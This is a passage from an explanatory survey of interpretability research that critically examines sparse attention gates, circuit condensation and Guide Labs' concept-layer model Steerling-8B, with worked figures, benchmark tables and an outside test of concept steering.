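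Let qᵢ be the query of token i, kⱼ the key of token j, and vⱼ the value that j would pass on. The gate is a random draw:

Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), otherwise 0

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)). A product of 4 opens the gate 98% of the time and a product of −4 only 2% of the time. The head then computes

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ ÷ √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ ÷ √d)

where d is the length of the queries and keys. This is ordinary attention except for the factor Aᵢⱼ, so the layer can replace the one in an existing model.

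Training requires calculating how a small change in the model would affect the number of open gates. That number changes in whole steps, so training uses its expected value, the sum of the σ's, which changes smoothly. To calculate how the gates affect the prediction, training uses a smooth approximation of the random draw.

The training problem is

max over λ > 0, min over θ, of: Σₗ E|Aₗ| + λ(loss − τ)

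where θ stands for the model's parameters, E|Aₗ| is the expected number of open gates in layer l, and τ is the highest acceptable loss. Training alternates between adjusting θ to lower this quantity and adjusting the multiplier λ to raise it. When the loss is above τ, λ grows and accuracy matters more. When the loss is below τ, λ shrinks and closing gates matters more.

With λ = 10,000, for example, closing a gate is worthwhile if it raises the loss by less than 0.0001. If λ falls to 1,000, the limit rises to 0.001. In the OLMo run, the loss stayed near its target while the pressure to close gates slowly increased. After about 100,000 steps the loss jumped, and the pressure eased automatically until the model recovered. A fixed penalty would not have eased. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner found that their network could lose all its connections when the penalty was too strong.

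The number of edges a head needs varies with the text, which is a problem for the simpler method of keeping the k largest attention weights for every token. Draye and colleagues show this variation in small models that add two-digit numbers. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer first attends to the digits that must be added, and the next layer attends to a carried 1 only if there is one. A fixed k would force that layer to attend to something even when there is nothing to carry. It would also remove edges from a head that needs many tokens at once, such as Gao and colleagues' bracket counter. With gates, a head can keep many edges for one token and none for the next, and the designer sets the acceptable loss instead of guessing k.

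### The price of 0.4%

Draye and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2, but for OLMo-7B they trained only low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the weight matrices. Training took about 14 days, using one H100 chip for GPT-2 and eight for OLMo, a modest amount of compute compared with weight-sparse training. The last two rows of the table follow from the models' published sizes, assuming the percentages count each token's edges to itself and to earlier tokens.

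| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per training passage | 64 | 512 |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention edges kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Possible edges into an average token, all heads | 4,680 | about 263,000 |
| Open edges into an average token | about 10 | about 1,160 |

"Without sacrificing performance" therefore means a small drop in performance that the designers chose in advance. Perplexity rises by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. By the rough conversion from Elhage and colleagues' experiments, OLMo's 0.04 increase in loss is like using a model about a fifth smaller. *Understanding AI from the Inside* more accurately describes performance after such training as close to the original.

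The baseline may also be slightly weak, because the sparse GPT-2 was trained for a further 1.2 million steps on short passages. A dense GPT-2 with the same extra training might have reached a loss below 3.48, which would make the sparse model's disadvantage larger than 0.02.

The passages are also short, at 64 tokens or about 50 words. GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens and OLMo-7B 2,048. A model may need few edges within one paragraph and many more to find a name mentioned several pages earlier, so matching the loss on short passages gives little information about long-range recall. Draye and colleagues call for tests on larger models and on tasks that need dense or long-range attention.

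The percentage of edges kept can mislead, just as the percentage of active neurons can. OLMo keeps only twice GPT-2's percentage, but more than 100 times as many edges per token, because it has more heads and processed longer passages. Nobody can read all 1,160 of OLMo's edges for every token, so the practical benefit depends on how many of them matter for a particular prediction.

### Smaller circuits

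Draye and colleagues looked for circuits in the sparse and original models. One task gives the model a text such as "Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to", where the answer is "John". In another, the text gives the year a war or a protest started, and the model has to fill in a later year for its end. They also used a copying task and, in OLMo, one where the model completes the documentation of a Python function.

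They ranked heads and edges by their effect on the answer, kept only the highest-ranked ones, and counted how many they needed to recover 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models usually needed fewer heads, and their circuits had up to about 100 times fewer edges. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, puts the largest reduction at 97-fold.

As with weight-sparse models, some of that reduction is automatic. The number of heads is better evidence because the sparse models still have all their heads. The sparse GPT-2 needed fewer heads than the original with a separate ranking for each sentence, but more with one ranking for the whole year-completion task. Draye and colleagues suspect that the sparse model solves different examples of this task with different circuits. If so, each explanation is shorter, but a reader needs several of them to understand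 the task.

These are also deletion tests, and deletion tests can favour circuits that the full model doesn't use.

### Why a head attends where it does

Attribution graphs are more detailed explanations. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trace how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They treat the attention weights as constants when tracing, so a graph may show that information moved from one word to another without showing why a head attended to the first word.

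To fill this gap, a person has to break down each query–key product into the features that produced it. In a dense model, they would have to repeat this for each of the many heads that connect any two positions. Sparse attention leaves only a few such heads, which makes the analysis feasible.

Draye and colleagues demonstrate this with a sparse GPT-2 prompted for the opposite of "large". Its graph has 459 features, or 82 after they remove the least influential. Most of these belong to four groups: opposites, size, quotation marks or brackets, and the answer itself. Only a few heads contribute much to the link between "large" and the position where the model answers, and these heads attend almost exclusively to "large". They do so because of features related to size and opposition. Draye and colleagues conclude that the heads retrieve the representation of "large" and transform it into that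 of "small". The same analysis of the dense model gave a much more complicated circuit.

This improves on a heatmap, which shows the size of an attention weight but not the reason for it. But it explains only one short prompt, and it depends on how well the transcoder approximates the MLP layers. The graph's replacement score was 0.82, which means that 82% of the influence passes through the transcoder's features and the other 18% passes through its errors, which have no readable description.

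### What a closed gate doesn't block

A closed gate multiplies a token's value by zero, so that value can't enter the head's output. This is a stronger guarantee than a small attention weight gives. But in the published formula, softmax normalizes over all the tokens before the gates apply, so a blocked token can still change how much the other tokens contribute.

Suppose d = 64, so √d = 8, and a token has query–key products of 8, −8 and −8 with three others. The gate for the first will almost certainly open, and the other two will almost certainly stay closed. Softmax gives the open edge a weight of 0.79. If the blocked tokens change and their products fall to −16, that weight rises to 0.91. With 20 blocked tokens at −8 instead of two, it would be only 0.27, but a diagram of the open edges would look the same in all three cases.

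A head with one open edge to a bracket could therefore measure the length of the text, because every blocked token dilutes the bracket's weight. Gao and colleagues' bracket counter relied on this kind of dilution. The formula shows only that this is possible here, not that the trained models do it. Researchers could check by changing the keys of blocked tokens while holding every gate fixed and seeing whether the output changes.

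Blocked tokens can also have an influence by an indirect route. If B reads from A in one layer and C reads from B in the next, C can receive information about A without an edge between them. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner deal with this by counting whole paths through the network:

paths = (A_L + I) … (A₂ + I)(A₁ + I)

where Aₗ is the table of open gates in layer l and I, the identity matrix, stands for each token's connection to itself. Their penalty applies to the total number of paths. Draye and colleagues' penalty counts the edges in each layer separately, and the number of paths can grow quickly even when edges are few. If every token had just one open edge per layer besides its connection to itself, 2¹² = 4,096 paths would lead to the last token through GPT-2's 12 layers.

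This kind of mixing also makes edges harder to interpret. Edges in SPARTAN are easy to interpret because each token stands for an object. But in the later layers of a language model, the numbers at the word "large" may describe much of the sentence. Meister and colleagues found only a weak relationship between internal representations and the words at the same positions.

The MLP layers, which contain about two-thirds of the weights in GPT-2's layers, stay dense. The retraining changed them too, so some of the computation that attention used to do may have moved into them. If so, the attention pattern would be simpler but the processing at each token would be more complicated. Draye and colleagues suggest combining their method with sparse weights or sparse mixtures of experts. They leave open whether a model trained with sparse attention from the start would have different or simpler circuits.

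### Whether the circuits explain the original model

*Understanding AI from the Inside* takes the results as a sign that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. They are redundant in the sense that a model can learn to do without them. But the original model may still have used them, because retraining could have taught the network to do the same work in another way.

The training target allows this because it only limits the average loss on ordinary text. The sparse model does not have to make the same predictions as the original or compute them by the same steps. A circuit in the sparse GPT-2 is therefore a hypothesis about how the original GPT-2 works.

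No independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest successor, *Circuit Condensation*, checks the link to the original model more directly. It simplifies one chosen behaviour at a time by removing connections between heads, MLP layers and the output, and repeats three steps:

1. It ranks the remaining connections by their estimated effect and removes the weakest, at first 30% of them.
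2. It trains a low-rank adapter so that what is left reproduces the original model's output probabilities.
3. It keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task stays within five percentage points and perplexity on other text within 5%. Otherwise it goes back and tries a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar trains the adapter on the original model's probabilities rather than on correct answers, because an adapter trained on the answers could learn a new way to produce them through the remaining connections. Matching the probabilities is a sensible precaution, but it constrains only the outputs.

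Across four behaviours and eight models with up to four billion parameters, the circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those from the best method that doesn't change the weights. Running the same search without retraining gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, by a factor of 7.4 on average. Most of the reduction therefore comes from retraining, which is a further reason not to assume that the edges it removes were unused before.

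The condensed circuits chose the same answer as the original model in a median of 96.5% of test examples. They also predicted where the original would make mistakes, with a median AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits of the same size found without retraining. Only 11 of the 32 cases allowed this comparison, and these covered only two of the four behaviours.

GPT-2's circuit for the task with Mary and John is a harder test, because earlier researchers had already identified 26 heads and described what each does. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which are among those 26. It omits several backup heads, which mainly take over when other heads fail. Senthil Kumar therefore calls it a sufficient part of the known mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

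Some of the circuits are small enough to test every subset of their connections, which is infeasible for a circuit with hundreds. Of 19 such small circuits, 11 contained no smaller circuit that worked equally well. But the method raised perplexity on unseen encyclopedia text by a median of 9%, and it has to be run again for every behaviour. Condensing the circuit for one behaviour did not make the other three easier to trace, whereas Draye and colleagues retrain the model once to simplify its attention on any text.

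## A concept layer in an eight-billion-parameter language model (2026)

Sparse attention and circuit condensation both start from an already trained model. Guide Labs, a San Francisco startup, instead trained a new language model with a layer of named concepts just before its output. The model, Steerling-8B, has 8.4 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts, whereas Sun and colleagues' version of Llama 3 for news had four. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B in a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which Guide Labs published in June 2026 and expanded in August.

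Guide Labs sells this approach and is the source of nearly all the measurements of the model. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised 2026), its chief executive, Adebayo, presents Steerling-8B as proof of a new way to build AI. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* reports that the company raised $9 million in seed funding. Before releasing the model, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo announced in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (December 2025) that they had reached this size "without sacrificing performance".

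### How the layer splits a prediction

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It doesn't write one token after another but fills in hidden tokens, in blocks of 64, and can fill several at once. For each position, a 32-layer transformer, the opaque encoder, produces a list h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would pass h straight to the linear readout. Steerling-8B first rewrites it as a sum of three parts:

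h = named part + unnamed part + residual

1. For the named part, a small network gives each named concept a value between 0 and 1. Every concept also has a learned vector. The model takes the 32 strongest concepts, multiplies their vectors by their values and adds up the results.
2. The unnamed part works the same way, but with 101,196 concepts that training discovers without labels. The model uses the 128 strongest.
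3. The residual is whatever remains of h after subtracting the other two parts.

Because the readout is linear, each logit is the sum of the same three parts. If the named concepts contribute 1.4 to the logit for the word "risk", the unnamed concepts 2.1 and the residual −0.5, the logit is 3.0. A reader can then divide the 1.4 among at most 32 named concepts.

In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. For part of the answer, the highest-ranked concepts are "Risk and Danger" at 0.017 and "Investing and Capital Markets" at 0.011. The list also includes "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". These concepts suit the passage, but the five contributions shown add up to only 0.052. Unless the total for all contributions is unusually small, most of the explanation lies outside the list.

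The sum is exact because the residual is defined by subtraction. If the small network had assigned the named concepts 0.4 instead of 1.4, the residual would have been +0.5 instead of −0.5, and the logit would still be 3.0. With the residual included, the readout receives the same h it would receive without the concept layer. Shuffling the concepts' names or replacing their vectors with random ones would also leave the sum exact. An exact sum therefore isn't evidence that the model relies on its named concepts. That evidence has to come from how the model was trained and from tests that remove or change the parts.

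### Labels for a trillion tokens

No existing list of concepts covered the range of text that a language model is trained on, so Guide Labs built one with a system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with about 10 to 15 tags each, such as "gaming" or "how-to". Atlas sorted the 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model then named the remaining clusters, and Atlas merged near-duplicates. About 33,600 of the final labels concern subject matter, roughly 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups, and eight cover what Guide Labs calls alignment-relevant categories. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text.

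The last step made the labels worse. On a scale from 1 (absent) through 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central to the passage), a language model gave the original tags an average of 3.62 and the smaller model's labels 2.94. The same language model had written the original tags, which might have inflated its scores, but people who rated a small sample gave scores about 0.4 higher.

Guide Labs also checked whether the names make sense to people. Annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in a concept's passages. In 55% of responses they recognised a concept, and in 17% they judged the words incoherent. Other annotators rated possible names without knowing their source. They gave Atlas's names 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and the names of related but different concepts 2.08 to 2.72.

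This is good evidence that Atlas names groups of passages sensibly, although the second test covered only 34 concepts. But the evidence concerns only the training text, so the value that Steerling-8B assigns to a well-named concept could still follow something other than what the name describes.

### Four losses and the risk of leakage

Training minimises the sum of four losses:

- The language-modelling loss penalises poor guesses of the hidden tokens.
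- The concept loss penalises named concepts whose values disagree with Atlas's labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed part to match what is left of h after subtracting the concepts that Atlas found in the passage. This keeps the residual small.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts.

Atlas labels whole passages, while the model assigns concept values to single tokens. The concept loss therefore combines a concept's values k₁, k₂, … over the passage into one probability that the concept appears somewhere:

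1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

Values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at three tokens give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. But a value of only 0.01 at every token of a 150-token passage gives 0.78, so the model can largely satisfy a label without learning which words express the concept.

The independence loss also misses some dependencies because it detects only linear relationships. If a named signal takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and an unnamed signal is its square, their correlation is zero, even though the named signal completely determines the unnamed one.

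Because the encoder and the concept layer train together, the design is open to the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues described. Guide Labs guards against this mainly by replacing the model's concept values with Atlas's labels. It does so every time at first and half the time later in the main run, then gradually stops during mid-training, a shorter second stage.

A test on models with about 1.5 billion parameters suggests that this protection matters. Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well the words promoted by each concept's vector fit the concept's name. When the program kept using labels half the time, the score rose to about 3.7 out of 5. When it stopped using them early, the score stayed near 2.6. Stopping early did not affect accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, so a model can lose much of the connection between its concepts and their names without its benchmark scores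 falling.

Steerling-8B scored 3.77 at the end of mid-training. That stage also made the model rely less on the residual by randomly dropping 30% of it instead of 10%, and penalised correlation between the residual and the named part. The measured dependence between the named and unnamed parts fell by 19%, after rising sharply late in the main run. But none of Guide Labs' four metrics measures leakage directly, as Parisini and colleagues' scores do, or compares the named concepts with random ones.

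### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability by five conditions. The first three concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning.

1. **Nativeness:** the concepts are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. **Agreement:** the explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it, within a stated tolerance.
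3. **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the kind of change in question.
4. **Interpretation:** each concept's description accurately states what its value encodes.
5. **Coverage:** the concepts account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest as a residual.

They add that a model can meet these conditions even if parts of it can't be understood, because the definition covers particular questions about an output, not every neuron or attention head. The 32 layers that compute the concept values remain opaque.

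Steerling-8B meets the agreement condition perfectly for one kind of change. Deleting the named part of the "risk" logit while holding everything else fixed lowers the logit from 3.0 to 1.6, as the explanation predicts. As with RETAIN, the explanation can't predict the effect of deleting words from the prompt, because the encoder then recomputes all three parts. Nativeness also depends on holding the residual fixed. If the model recomputes the residual after the edit, the change cancels out.

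To estimate how much each word of the prompt matters, Guide Labs uses integrated gradients, a method that gradually turns a "hidden" marker into the actual word and averages the output's sensitivity along the way. Steerling-8B was trained on many hidden tokens, so the starting point is valid, which is an advantage over ordinary language models. The points in between are blends of the marker and a word, which training never included, although Madsen and colleagues say the whole path is valid.

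For coverage, they compute a contribution score:

(|named| + |unnamed|) ÷ (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

For "risk", the score is 3.5 ÷ 4.0 = 87.5%. The named concepts supply only 1.4 ÷ 4.0 = 35% of the total magnitude. The score would still be 87.5% if the named concepts supplied nothing and the unnamed concepts supplied all 3.5.

Steerling-8B's actual average is 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. The technical report doesn't divide the 87.6% between named and unnamed concepts, so readers can't tell how much of a typical prediction Atlas's names describe. Under the definition, that share matters more than the total, because every concept needs a description and the unnamed ones have none when training ends.

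Even a small residual can determine which word the model makes more likely. Suppose "danger", like "risk", gets 1.4 from named concepts and 2.1 from unnamed ones, but −1.5 from the residual. Its logit is then 2.0, so the model gives "risk" about 2.7 times the probability of "danger", entirely because of the difference in their residuals, which nobody can interpret.

There is better evidence that the concepts matter as a group. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on scores on several benchmarks, so the named and unnamed parts together are nearly sufficient for those tasks. Removing the unnamed part as well would show what the named concepts can do alone.

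Guide Labs names the unnamed concepts afterwards, from the words their vectors promote most. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode characters. On a measure of coherence computed from the model, the unnamed concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30, against 0.35 to 0.45 for the named ones. A language model rated both kinds about equally crisp and useful. The promoted words show what a concept does to the output, but not what in the text activates it.

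### Steering with concepts

Each concept has a vector, so a user can try to bring a topic into the text by adding that concept's vector to the encoder's activity. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, calls adding, removing and combining topics in this way "concept algebra". The program adds the vector at a chosen layer and every layer after it, scaled so that the maximum direct effect on any word's logit is the same for every concept.

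After the main training run, adding a concept's vector worked poorly. For about a third of the less frequent concepts, the concept's value stayed near zero no matter how strongly the researchers added its vector. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having encountered such additions in training, which violated their own validity condition. They therefore added four short phases to mid-training, in which they add a concept's vector and reward the model for activating that concept and producing words typical of it.

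A language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the requested concept and one for how well it read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Before mid-training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
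| Before mid-training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steered text expresses the concept more strongly than prompted text, but it reads worse. Even after extra training phases, steering's combined score only matches the earlier model's score with a simple prompt. The improvement from those phases is limited evidence that the model uses the concepts in its ordinary predictions, because the phases directly taught it to respond to injected vectors.

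Removing a topic needs another step. Subtracting a concept's vector lowers the logits of words that fit the concept but raises those of words that point the opposite way. When the researchers subtracted a concept for publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoint" became more likely. They now also lower the logits of the matching words directly and leave all other words alone:

new logit = old logit − s × max(a, 0)

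Here a is the concept's effect on the word and s is the chosen strength. Neither depends on the text so far, so this step acts like a fixed penalty on a list of words.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes suppression to correct harmful outputs, including instructions for making explosives. A fixed penalty could also hinder a safety warning that needs the same words.

### What the layer costs

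Madsen and colleagues say that interpretability imposes "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". They support this claim best for parameter count. The concept list stays the same size as the model grows, so the concept layer's share of the parameters shrinks.

| Parameters without the layer | Added by the layer | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million | 73.6 million | 89% |
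| 86.5 million | 104 million | 55% |
| 401 million | 139 million | 26% |
| 1.5 billion | 208 million | 12% |
| 5.7 billion | 313 million | 5% |
| About 8 billion (Steerling-8B) | about 330 million | 4% |

Guide Labs expects the share to be below 1% in models as large as today's largest. That assumes the list of concepts stays the same, but the company hopes to expand it to millions. In the present design, each named concept needs two vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a million concepts would add 8.2 billion parameters to Steerling-8B, roughly doubling its size.

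To measure the loss, Guide Labs trained small models with and without the layer on the same data, using both next-token and diffusion designs. This is the right comparison, but the researchers show the gap only in graphs, without giving a number. Ismail and colleagues had earlier made the same comparison with a version that had no residual and described a "modest constant penalty", also without a number.

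The technical report does give the results of fitting curves to the losses. A more negative exponent means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. The floor is the estimated loss with unlimited parameters and data.

| Model | Exponent | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, ordinary | −0.060 | 1.857 |
| Next-token, with concepts | −0.070 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion, ordinary | −0.053 | 2.658 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 1.942 |

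These fits are unsuitable for estimating how much the concept layer would worsen text prediction in a large model. Taken literally, they predict that the layer would improve it. Madsen and colleagues give a more likely explanation for the trend. The smallest models use most of their parameters for the concept list, so they start off badly and then improve unusually fast as they grow, which biases the fits.

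The comparison also covers a narrower range than the "three orders of magnitude" that Guide Labs advertises. The small models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, and the models with and without the layer overlap over only about a tenfold range. The full range exceeds three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations. Guide Labs reports no ordinary model of that size trained on the same data, so the layer's effect on performance at eight billion parameters is unknown.

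The fits predict the interpretable models' own progress better. From the small models, the researchers predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is respectable for a 250-fold increase in compute, but the error of 0.11 is nearly three times the loss increase that Draye and colleagues accepted for OLMo. The two losses aren't strictly comparable, but making a model interpretable could increase its loss by an amount that matters and is still smaller than the forecast's error.

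Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times more compute, average 57.8%. The difference is 6.2 points, or about 11% of the others' average, which is consistent with Guide Labs' figure of "approximately 10%". The difference is larger for OLMo 2, which scores 67.3%, and for LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the comparison, which scores 61.8%.

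Steerling-8B beats Llama 2 (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) only because of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Mid-training on mathematical text raised its GSM8K score from 14.0% to 44.4%, far above the scores of those two older models. Without GSM8K, it trails both by one to two points.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in data, compute and design. Steerling-8B's training also hid too many tokens late in the main run, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before mid-training restored it. The layer may therefore reduce performance by less than the shortfall suggests.

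A layer that really restricted the readout would probably hurt performance more. When Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without the residual, its loss was much higher throughout training, and its accuracy on HellaSwag was about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Ismail and colleagues had reported that earlier models without a residual performed almost like ordinary ones. The results differ possibly because the newer design saves memory by confining the vectors of all the unnamed concepts to 256 independent directions, so they can't reproduce most of what h contains. The residual restores the lost accuracy, but it also lets information bypass the concepts.

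### Do the named concepts drive the output?

Soon after the release, a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected to training the concepts on labels. The post compared this to the "Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model against the tool used to inspect it. It argued that such training could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts it reports have no causal effect on its decisions.

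Guide Labs does not seem to have answered the post directly, but the technical report addresses the point it raises. Madsen and colleagues distinguish a concept's numerical effect from the meaning of its name. If a value called "sports" leaked information about gender, the explanation would still give the value's effect on the logit correctly, but the name would be incomplete. They treat this as a failure of the interpretation condition, which the labels and losses are meant to reduce.

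This answers part of the objection. Once the residual is fixed, a named concept has a definite effect on the logit, and its label is meant to keep its meaning stable. But the labels come from a separate program that reads the text, so they describe a passage's topics, not how the model produces its output. According to the release announcement, Steerling-8B detects known concepts with an AUC of 0.962. A model could do this even if most of its output depended on the unnamed concepts and the residual.

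An outside test gave discouraging but weak evidence. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Steerling-8B could spot medical emergencies in short case descriptions. In cases written by a doctor, the model found 47 of 132 hazards. For each case, the researchers changed the values of the 20 named concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard. As a control, they set 20 random concepts to zero.

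| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards now found | Found hazards now missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 associated with the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| 20 random | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The chosen concepts did no better than random ones (p = 0.84), and both changes did proportionally more harm than good. The researchers also set the hazard concepts to the high end of the values seen in cases the model had caught. This corrected 19 misses and lost 24 correct detections, almost the same as switching the concepts off. If the concepts drove the answers in the way their names suggest, setting them high and switching them off should have had opposite effects.

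The random control suggests that the model's answers were unstable to begin with. After the change, the model found 31% of the hazards it had missed before and 38% of those it had found before, so its first answer barely predicted its second. Basu and colleagues' default settings drew words at random, and they report no repeat run with the concepts unchanged, so some of the reversals may not have been caused by steering.

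The task was also poorly suited to the model. Guide Labs had released a base model that wasn't trained to follow instructions, and Basu and colleagues classified its free-form answers by searching for keywords. They describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, although only about 8% belong to medicine. Their result is a reason not to rely on concept edits to correct medical errors, but it can't show whether the named concepts drive Steerling-8B's ordinary predictions.
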